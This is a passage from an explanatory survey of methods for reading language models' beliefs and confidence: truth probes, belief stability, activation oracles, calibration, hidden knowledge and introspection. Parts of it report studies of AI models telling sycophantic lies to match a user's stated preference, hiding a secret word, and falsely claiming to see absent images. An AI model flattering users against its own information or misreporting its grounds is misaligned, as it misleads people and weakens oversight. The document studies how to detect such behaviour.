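and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The readings must also extend to combinations, so that a method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" works when "and" joins them. Researchers can test all this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

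Many things other than truth are coherent. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes largely by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to one. A probe for what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could meet that requirement, and a probe for what most Westerners believe could roughly meet it.

Uniformity means that the same way of reading the states works across subjects. It matters because a truth probe is meant to read statements that nobody could label for its training. Researchers test it by training a probe on one subject, such as the locations of cities, and applying it to another, such as the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against a single direction for truth. Marks and Tegmark found different directions even for positive and negated statements about cities. But Herrmann and Levinstein think uniformity depends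 partly on the available methods. If researchers learned where to look for each kind of statement, a more complicated procedure could work across subjects even if a single direction did not. Uniformity alone doesn't show that a probe reads truth, because a probe for the past tense would also work on every subject.

The last standard, use, requires the state to function as a belief in producing the output. Researchers test this by steering, but the expected result is less clear than it is with grammar. If someone edits the internal state for "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". Changing a belief has no such fixed effect, since a model trained to inform and a model trained to deceive would both do better with true beliefs but would write different things. Use is also not enough to show that a state is a belief, because a model uses its state for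 the plural too, and that is not a belief about anything.

A state that met all four standards could still be wrong about a particular statement. The standards concern what the model believes, in a functional sense, and even someone whose beliefs are generally accurate has some false ones.

### How well current models meet the standards

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards to language models. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on single attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention step. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was moderate. When the training data were diverse, the directions for truth were consistent across subjects.

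The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays in a system, not because of what the system is made of. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness could accept all the measurements and still reject the conclusion.

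For an observer checking one statement, moderate coherence is the most important of these findings. If a reading can change with the wording, it makes sense to take readings for several wordings and for the negation, and to give them little weight if they conflict. The uniformity result also means that the observer needs to know what the probe was trained on, because there is less reason to trust a probe on medicine if it was trained only on cities than if it was trained on many subjects.

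A model may also represent two statements as equally likely to be true, yet hold one of them less firmly. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that rates "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" as equally likely but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. They measure this difference by how often the model keeps a belief when it considers it together with other statements that it does not reject.

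Their probe sorts statements into true, false and neither. Let $B$ be the statements it classifies as true and $X$ the larger set that it classifies as true or neither. The stability of a belief $P$ in $B$ is

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X \text{, other than } P \text{, with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X \text{, other than } P}.$$

The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements in $B$. Dies and colleagues estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$ by having the model process a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and applying a probe to its activations. If $X$ contains 100 other statements and $\Pr(P \mid x)$ stays above $t$ for 88 of them, the stability of $P$ is 0.88.

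That was the typical average for statements about city locations across the study's 12 open models. It was 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for what drugs are used to treat. A statement's probability alone accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. The same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, though Dies and colleagues note that the shared test statements and probing method might explain some of the agreement. The underlying probabilities were seldom exactly coherent but usually needed only small adjustments to become so.

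They then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones changed more on average in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. So an internal reading can help predict whether a model will keep its answer when challenged. But a stable answer may still be false, because a misconception that fits with everything else a model has learned could be very stable.

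### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

One can also test for beliefs without examining the model's internals. Wilder, a computer scientist, argues that attributing beliefs to a system is useful if its behaviour is coherent enough that knowing those beliefs helps predict what it will do next. The prediction has to work through something that resembles reasonable decision-making, since plenty of predictable systems have no beliefs. Without that restriction, one could explain any behaviour by making up sufficiently strange beliefs.

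Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment produced the higher result. They asked 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the answer was, as a number or on a scale, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

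Some of the decisions were the same choice worded differently. A model might be told to act if the probability is above one third, or that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it can take a bet that wins two points or loses one. Anyone maximising the expected result should use the same probability threshold in all three cases.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes/no decision $j$, the probability of "yes" depends on $z$ through

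$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\beta_j$ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models the predictions ranked the answers correctly in 80% to 95% of comparisons, on a measure that generalises AUROC. Predictions for the best models stayed accurate for wordings and subject areas that had played no part in fitting the formula. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

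Weaker models were less coherent, and some needed a higher probability before acting when the choice was presented as a bet. For the best models, the answer to one direct request for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Reading the internal states of such models is therefore useful only if it improves on asking them, at least when the model has no reason to hide what it represents.

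Smolin and Wilder predicted the models' answers, not who had kidney disease, so a model that consistently overestimated the risk could still score perfectly on their test. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs, and they do not try to settle whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state.

They also found that the belief can belong to a single run as well as to the model. In a further experiment, two models reasoned about the same case several times and gave a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. To learn what led to a particular answer, an observer should therefore take readings from the run that produced it.

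### Translating activations into words

A probe answers only the question that researchers trained it for. Other methods try to describe activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about activations. The oracle receives a prompt with a placeholder for each recorded activation, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?". At an early layer, the researchers add the recorded activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

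$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The oracle then answers the way it would answer any other prompt. Its training used about a million examples, including yes/no questions about texts, questions about the instructions a model had received, and exercises in predicting the words that came before or after the activations.

If an oracle answers "yes" for "Obama was born in Honolulu", it may be judging the sentence from its own knowledge rather than describing how the other model represents it. The activations contain enough information about the input that the oracle may be able to recover the sentence from them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes a test for this, in which a separate model reconstructs the input text from the activations and an ordinary language model answers the question from the reconstruction.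 If the language model does as well as the method under test, the activations need not have revealed anything that the input did not.

In a different check, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people, gave the models only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. The oracle had never been trained on these facts, so it could not answer from its own knowledge. It answered about 14% of the questions correctly for the open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained baseline. Oracles for Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, reached about 35%. The activations evidently carried some of the information, but for ordinary stored facts like these, asking the open models directly worked far better than asking the oracle. The models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly.

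Oracles are more useful when a model's answers don't state what it represents. Karvonen and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states.

An oracle's answer is also a claim made by a language model, and it can be confidently made up. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study in which about half of the free-text answers from one group of oracles were too generic to check. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*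 (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in the activations from an oracle's ability to put it into words, and warns that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

One simple check is to ask the oracle the same question several times and keep only the answers that agree, which *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* mentions as a way to reduce hallucinations. Another is to give the oracle activations from an unrelated prompt. If its description stays the same, the description did not depend on the activations. A harder check is to change the supposed state and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

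Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a method that does without a second language model. Their "Jacobian lens" estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change in the activations affects the final layer at the same and later positions, and average this over 1,000 prompts:

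$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The output is a ranked list of single words.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the lens's list just before the model wrote it. Replacing the part of the activations for "Soccer" with the corresponding part for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". Tests like this give the lens better causal support than an untested description has. For a typical concept, the part of the activations that the lens reads accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the activations, but it had far more influence than the rest on what the model reported.

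A list of words also leaves out what the model represents about them. "Honolulu" near the top of the list could mean that the model is about to give it as Obama's birthplace, or that it is about to reject it. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list. When the model was told to ignore a subject, the corresponding words appeared on the list less often than when it was told to concentrate on it, but still more often than when it was given no instruction. A word's presence therefore shows that the model is processing a concept, but not that it represents any statement about that concept as true.

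### Who can take these readings

Probes, steering, oracles and the Jacobian lens all require access to a model's activations. Anyone with suitable hardware can get these from an open-weight model, but people who use a closed model through an app or a paid API normally receive only its output. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, three co-authors at Anthropic ran the experiments on Claude Haiku 3.5. The Jacobian lens experiments are mainly on Anthropic's own models, though the public website Neuronpedia has readings from open models.

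An outside user could run the same question through an open model and probe that instead, but the readings would describe the open model. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and only one of them may have been given the relevant text or image. Behavioural tests can be run on closed models directly, and Smolin and Wilder included two from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. For internal readings, users of a closed model depend on the developer to take them and report them accurately.

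## What internal readings track

A probe with excellent test scores may be useless on the statements people want to check, because it may detect a stand-in for truth, such as familiarity. Researchers look for such stand-ins by testing the probe on kinds of statements it was not trained on.

### Statements containing "not"

One of the simplest tests of this kind is to add the word "not" to a statement. Levinstein and Herrmann's 2024 study found probes that failed this test. They followed a design by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell and had been trained on affirmative statements. A probe that tracked truth should have passed, since "Paris is not in France" is false for the same reason that "Paris is in France" is true.

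Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, located the failure by training a separate probe at every layer. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They trained the probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly but gave the false ones higher scores.

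A probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" may detect only whether the city and the country belong together. It would then wrongly classify "Paris is not in France" as true. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation connected with truth lay along a direction that reverses when a statement is negated, and how much lay along one that does not. At layer 7 the shares were about 38% and 10%. They were equal at layer 12, and in the middle layers the direction that does not reverse had the larger share. Probes trained on affirmative statements in those middle layers classified negated statements correctly. Testing a layer 7 probe only on affirmative statements would not have revealed the problem.

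Probes from later layers still failed when a statement took several steps to check. To check "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", the model needs the same knowledge of where cities are, but it also has to count. A probe trained on such statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations did contain usable information, but a probe trained on similar statements with only two cities reached 0.57. Probes for sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three. The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out that length contributed.

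The wording around a statement also affects how well a probe works. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement about a city, the probe's direction was almost unrelated to the one for the bare statement. At some layers, a probe trained on bare statements lost much of its accuracy when the question was added. A probe's accuracy on a list of sentences is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the same sentences in a conversation.

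### Transfer between kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more widely and on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. They also built two sets of lies.

For the set of sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a biography of a user with a relevant degree who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. For the other set, which they called expectation-inverted, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so they counted true statements as lies.

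Every probe was nearly perfect on the kind of statement it was trained on, with an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on one of the five ordinary kinds also worked well on the other four, and on some earlier tests of deception. But they scored about 0.55, little better than chance, on the two new sets of lies.

The probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies had the lowest result, an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. True statements were labeled "lie" in its training data. If the probe had partly learned to detect plain truth, that would explain why it ranked ordinary statements the wrong way round.

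A single probe trained on all the sets did about as well on each set as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has some directions that work for every kind of truth, some that work for only one kind, and others in between. A probe that fails to transfer may have found a mixture of these, so its failure doesn't rule out a shared direction.

But this shared direction can't simply track whether a sentence is true, because to score well on every set, the probe has to rank true sentences above false ones in the ordinary sets and below them in the expectation-inverted set. The direction may be closer to tracking whether a speaker is being honest by the standards of the conversation. The probe's success also doesn't guarantee that it will work on a subject missing from the joint training.

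The model may not use the direction shared across kinds of truth. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the shared direction made it slightly worse.

Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost exactly by comparing the directions of two probes, $w_A$ and $w_B$. The usual measure of similarity between directions treats all dimensions alike, but the activations hardly vary along most of them. They therefore weighted the comparison by $\Sigma$, which records how the activations vary on the test statements:

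$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the unweighted version. But an observer can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on a subject with no labelled statements, because $w_B$ is a probe trained on labelled statements from that subject.

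The failure on sycophantic lies matters most to anyone who wants to detect when a model agrees with a user despite having information that the user is wrong. Post-training seems to make these lies harder to detect. In the 70B model, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected them with an AUROC of 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 afterwards.

### Correct answers, associated errors and unassociated errors

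Tests of truth probes mostly use statements that the model is likely to judge correctly, but people are more likely to need help when the model is wrong.

Cheang and colleagues divided the model's own errors by how it arrived at them. If a model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston, it may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", a plausible city that has little to do with her. If it completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago", the error comes from an association it has learned, since text about Obama often mentions Chicago. The same association also produces the answer that Cheang and colleagues count as correct for the city where Obama studied.

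Both of these wrong answers are confident and false, so the researchers needed a test to tell them apart. They blocked attention from the person's name, as described earlier, and compared the next-word probabilities before and after with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $M$ is their average. The result is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing, and grows as the probabilities move apart. An error counts as associated if the shift is larger than the average shift for correct answers, and otherwise as unassociated.

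This cut-off is strict. It is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it, and an error that depends moderately on the name counts as unassociated. The two kinds of error are therefore divided by a cut-off on a continuous scale and are not naturally separate groups. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral 7B, a similar open model, made 1,284 and 7,655. The prompts asked for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, so the birthplace example is an illustration, not a test item.

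The activations for associated errors closely resembled those for correct answers. At the person's name, the two were about equally strong, while activations for unassociated errors were up to 5% weaker. Attention then carried about as much information from the name to the last word for associated errors as for correct answers. By layer 25, activations at the last word varied widely between prompts for both correct answers and associated errors. They stayed more alike for unassociated errors, as if the form of the question mattered more than the person.

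Some of this follows from the labelling, because the researchers used attention from the name to define the groups. As a further check, they directly corrupted the activations at the name and at the last word, which also had large effects on both correct answers and associated errors.

The Obama example shows why this kind of mistake looks like knowledge in the model's internal states. The model associates him with both cities, and each step of recall, from his name to the choice of a city, can be as strong for "Chicago" as for "Honolulu". "Chicago" is wrong because Obama was born in Honolulu, but that fact affects the activations only through what the model has learned. If the model has learned the wrong connection, or recalls the wrong one, its activations may show no sign of the error.

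Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various signals separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives AUROC values.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention from the last word to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the last word | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
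| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The popularity figures come from Wikipedia page views and do not involve the model's activations, yet on unassociated errors they did nearly as well as the best probe. Much of the information the probe provided there may have been that the person is obscure.

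The model itself had the same difficulty. The researchers trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to others. It then refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers instead trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

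Associated errors are also more common for popular subjects, which users are more likely to ask about. They made up 1% of Llama's answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of its answers about the most popular. Unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34% between the same two groups. A warning system that detects missing knowledge would therefore catch most mistakes about obscure people but miss a larger share of the mistakes about famous ones.

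The best probe's AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance, so the activations contain some information about associated errors. The activations of larger models, or of models that reason before answering, might contain more. Cheang and colleagues tested neither kind of model, and they used prompts that required short completions.

### Token probabilities, stated confidence and semantic entropy

The probability of the answer, in the table above, is the simplest way to measure a model's confidence. For an answer $a$ made up of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the model's probability of producing it after the question $q$ is

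$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

A model's output probabilities come from the last step of its computation, and some companies let users see them. They depend on wording as well as on the facts. A model may put most of its probability on one answer but split it between "Honolulu", "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "the city of Honolulu". Long answers also get lower probabilities because the probabilities of all their words are multiplied together. One way to reduce the effect of wording is to show the model a finished answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of the word "True".

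Stated confidence is simpler still. The user asks how likely the answer is to be right, and the model writes a number. *ConfidenceBench* tested this on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, wrote 200 questions with four options each, and scored the stated probabilities $p_i$ with the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

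where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence costs 0.81, while a right one costs 0.01. A model that guessed at random and always said 25% would score 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than a random guesser who reports chance-level confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The Brier score depends on how often a model is right as well as on how well its confidence tracks whether it is right, so it does not measure self-knowledge alone.

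Fifty of the questions asked for particular, current facts that the models had not perceived and could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models generally gave their confidence as about 25%, which is appropriate for a guess among four options, although several guessed right more often than that. Models of the same generation confidently described missing images when nobody asked them for a probability. Asking for a probability may therefore help a user find out that a model is guessing, though questions like the one about the kiosk also make it unusually obvious that the model lacks access to the answer.

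A model's stated confidence can be wrong because it misreports the model's internal signals, or because it reports them faithfully but the signals are mistaken. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that most research compares confidence with correctness and does not examine whether the model faithfully expresses its internal confidence. When a model makes an associated error, it could report its confidence with complete accuracy and still mislead the user.

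Another approach is to ask the question many times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares their meaning instead of their wording. It first groups the answers that mean the same thing, so the three versions of "Honolulu" count as one. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, a simple version of the measure is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

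If all ten answers mean "Honolulu", the entropy is 0. If eight mean "Honolulu" and two mean "Chicago", it is 0.50, and with five of each it is 0.69. A high value is a reason to doubt the answer.

Agreement among a model's sampled answers is a weaker reason to believe a claim than disagreement is to doubt it, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Cheang and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and found that agreement detected unassociated errors fairly well, at 0.84, but detected associated errors, which draw on links the model has learned, only at 0.62. A model that has learned to connect Obama with Chicago, for example, will tend to repeat an error based on that link. Similarly, ten matching descriptions of an X-ray may mean only that the question suggests the same finding each time.

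Comparing several of a model's answers can detect errors more accurately than reading its activations. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of three open models to detect faulty tool calls. These included cases where the model made up an output instead of calling the tool. The classifiers were right 73% to 86% of the time, compared with about 94% for methods that compared several answers. However, the classifiers took less computation because they needed only the run that produced the call.

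### Why calibration is not enough

A confidence signal is calibrated if it agrees with how often the model is right. A common way to measure this is to sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

$$\mathrm{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\mathrm{acc}_b - \mu_b)^2},$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share that are right, and $\mu_b$ is their average confidence. Zero is perfect.

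*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) shows that a model can have zero calibration error even when its confidence doesn't help users choose which answers to believe. This happens, for example, if a model answers 60% of the questions on a test correctly and reports 60% confidence in every answer. AUROC detects the problem, because a constant score ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

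Calibration, like reliability, depends on the set of questions. A model might report 60% confidence on every question in a test but be right about 90% of the famous people and 30% of the obscure ones. Its confidence would be far too low for the famous people and far too high for the obscure ones, but with equal numbers of each, the errors would cancel over the whole test.

The main contribution of Matta and colleagues is CoherenceBench, a set of tests that also checks whether a model's confidence in different answers could come from one consistent set of probabilities. Confidence in competing answers to a question should add up to 1. If a question has two parts, confidence in the whole should equal confidence in the first part multiplied by confidence in the second when the model is given the right answer to the first. If a correct answer to a hard question guarantees a correct answer to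 an easier one, the model should not be more confident about the hard one.

For example, a user might ask which country the director of a film was born in. The model has to identify the director and then recall where that person was born. If the user names the director, only the second step remains, so the model's confidence should not fall.

In the main experiments, on an open 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, confidence fell in 31% of such cases. The researchers measured confidence here as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. On 1,500 factual questions, this method was the best of three, with an AUROC of 0.825 and a calibration error of 0.251. The other two, stated confidence and the probability of "True", had AUROCs below 0.6 and calibration errors of at least 0.70.

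Stated confidence appeared more coherent than agreement on some of the tests, but only because the model was almost always nearly certain. Giving 100% to both a hard question and an easier one doesn't break the rule that the harder question can't get the higher probability. It also passes a test that requires one probability to equal the product of two others, since 1 equals 1 times 1. But when the model was nearly certain of each of several competing answers, the stated probabilities, which should sum to 1, missed that total by about 5 on average.

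The 31% is hard to interpret for two reasons. Agreement among samples may not accurately measure what the model represents as likely, and Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty measure would produce the same result as an incoherent model. A share based on 16 samples also varies by chance, so some small falls in confidence would occur even in a coherent model. The researchers argue against chance by showing that another problem, sensitivity to rewording, got worse with more samples, but this does not settle whether chance explains the falls in confidence.

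Comparing Llama 3.1 70B with a version further trained on human preferences, on a smaller set of questions, shows the limits of calibration more clearly. The further training reduced the calibration error from 0.365 to 0.325, but it also reduced the AUROC from 0.591 to 0.498, which is about chance. Someone choosing between the two models on calibration alone would have picked the one whose confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

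Matta and colleagues also found that asking a small Llama model to reason step by step reduced its errors on two-part questions by 41% but hardly changed its sensitivity to rewording. This only partly supports their claim that common remedies do not fix incoherence.

A coherent signal can also be wrong. A model that is certain Obama was born in Chicago, and equally certain that he was not born anywhere else, could pass all of these consistency tests. Incoherence is a reason not to treat a signal's numbers as probabilities, but an observer who finds a signal coherent still needs evidence that it has been right about similar claims.

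### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

The results on associated errors could suggest that activations offer little beyond the output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give the best evidence that they can offer more. They asked whether a model's internal states can identify a correct answer that the model's own probabilities do not favour, and defined knowledge in a way that allows a fair comparison. For a question $q$ and a method of scoring answers $S$,

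$$K_q(S) = \frac{\text{number of correct–incorrect pairs where } S \text{ ranks the correct answer higher}}{\text{number of correct–incorrect pairs}}.$$

Suppose a question has two correct answers, "Honolulu" and "Honolulu, Hawaii", and five incorrect ones, which makes ten pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If a method ranks the correct answer higher in eight of them, the model's knowledge score by that method is 0.8. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average score than every method that uses only the model's output probabilities.

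The researchers used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model grade them for correctness. They added the correct answer if it was not in the sample. A linear probe then scored every answer from the model's activations. They compared these scores with the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True".

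The probe outperformed the best competing method in all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

The researchers also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, which improved accuracy by 12% compared with taking the model's most probable continuation at each step. They estimate that a further 40% was unattainable because the samples didn't include the right answers.

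The comparison has two weak points. The probe was trained on around 2,000 other questions about the same four relations, while the output methods had no such training, so part of its advantage may come from what it learned about the questions, such as what a plausible record label looks like. The definition also requires an internal method to beat every possible output method, but the researchers could test only three. A better way of asking the model to check its answer might close some of the gap. However, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) supports the same pattern, reporting that internal states contain much more information about truthfulness than researchers had recognised.

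These findings are compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues. Gekhman and colleagues compared different answers to the same question and averaged over all the model's errors. A probe can do better than the output on that average and still do poorly on associated errors, which were a minority of errors in Cheang and colleagues' data. Even on associated errors, activations at Llama's last word reached 0.69, while the probability of the answer was at chance. Internal readings can therefore add some information but still be too unreliable to depend on.

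How much internal readings add in the largest current models is unknown. Cheang, Gekhman and Poulis, each with colleagues, used open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Healy and colleagues used models with up to 20 billion. Ying and colleagues' main model had 70 billion. Only *ConfidenceBench* covers closed frontier models, and it does so without access to their activations. Larger models know more facts, so they may make fewer errors from missing knowledge. If those errors disappear faster than the associated ones, a larger share of the remaining errors would be the kind that is hardest to detect from activations.

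## Asking the system how it knows

A user who can't read a model's activations can still ask it what a claim is based on. Models also give this information unprompted, with phrases like "I can see", "I recall" or "I am guessing". The sentence "I can see pneumonia in the left lung" contains a claim about the lung and a report of grounds, which is a claim about what the first claim is based on.

Models learn phrases like "I can see" from people, who usually do see what they say they see. A model can therefore use such a phrase fluently without having learned when it applies. The phrase adds support to the claim about the lung only if the model's use of it depends on the state it describes. When models produce mirages, there is no such dependence, because they write "I can see" with or without an X-ray.

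### Four conditions for introspection

Researchers usually treat this as a question about introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposes four conditions that a model's description of its internal state should meet, and leaves aside whether models have experiences.

| Condition | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | "I can see the X-ray" when no file arrived |
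| Causal grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | A model that calls itself a transformer only because training taught it to |
| Internality | The state affects the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written | A model that rereads its own hesitant answer and concludes that it was guessing |
| Representation of the state itself | The model registers a fact about its state before or while it reports it | A model that researchers push towards the word "love", and that writes "I am thinking about love" |

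The last condition is the hardest to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it. Other definitions are weaker or stronger. Comsa and Shanahan, whom *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* quotes, require only an accurate report and a causal process that links the report to the state. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) requires the model to be more reliable about itself than an outsider could be using no more computation.

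Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access of this kind is not enough for introspection without a representation of the state itself. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be reliable without representing the activations as a state of the model. But an observer who only wanted to know whether the activations had been altered could still use it, as people use thermometers. Accuracy and causal grounding therefore matter most when deciding whether to believe a claim. Internality matters too, because if the model had only reread its own answer, an observer could draw the same conclusion from the transcript.

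### Causal bypass

A report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Suppose developers train a model to write "I recall" when it has retrieved a fact about a person and "I am guessing" when it hasn't. Retrieval works better for famous people, so the model could learn to choose the phrase by how famous the person is. Its reports would usually be right, but it would still write "I recall" when it failed to retrieve a fact about a famous person.

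Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, named this problem causal bypassing. Let $S$ be the model's internal state and $R$ its report. Observing the model on ordinary inputs shows whether $\Pr(R \mid S=s)$ varies with $s$. Setting the state by hand, which statisticians write as $do(S=s)$, shows whether $\Pr(R \mid do(S=s))$ varies with $s$. In a causal bypass, the report varies with the state in ordinary use but stays the same when someone changes only the state.

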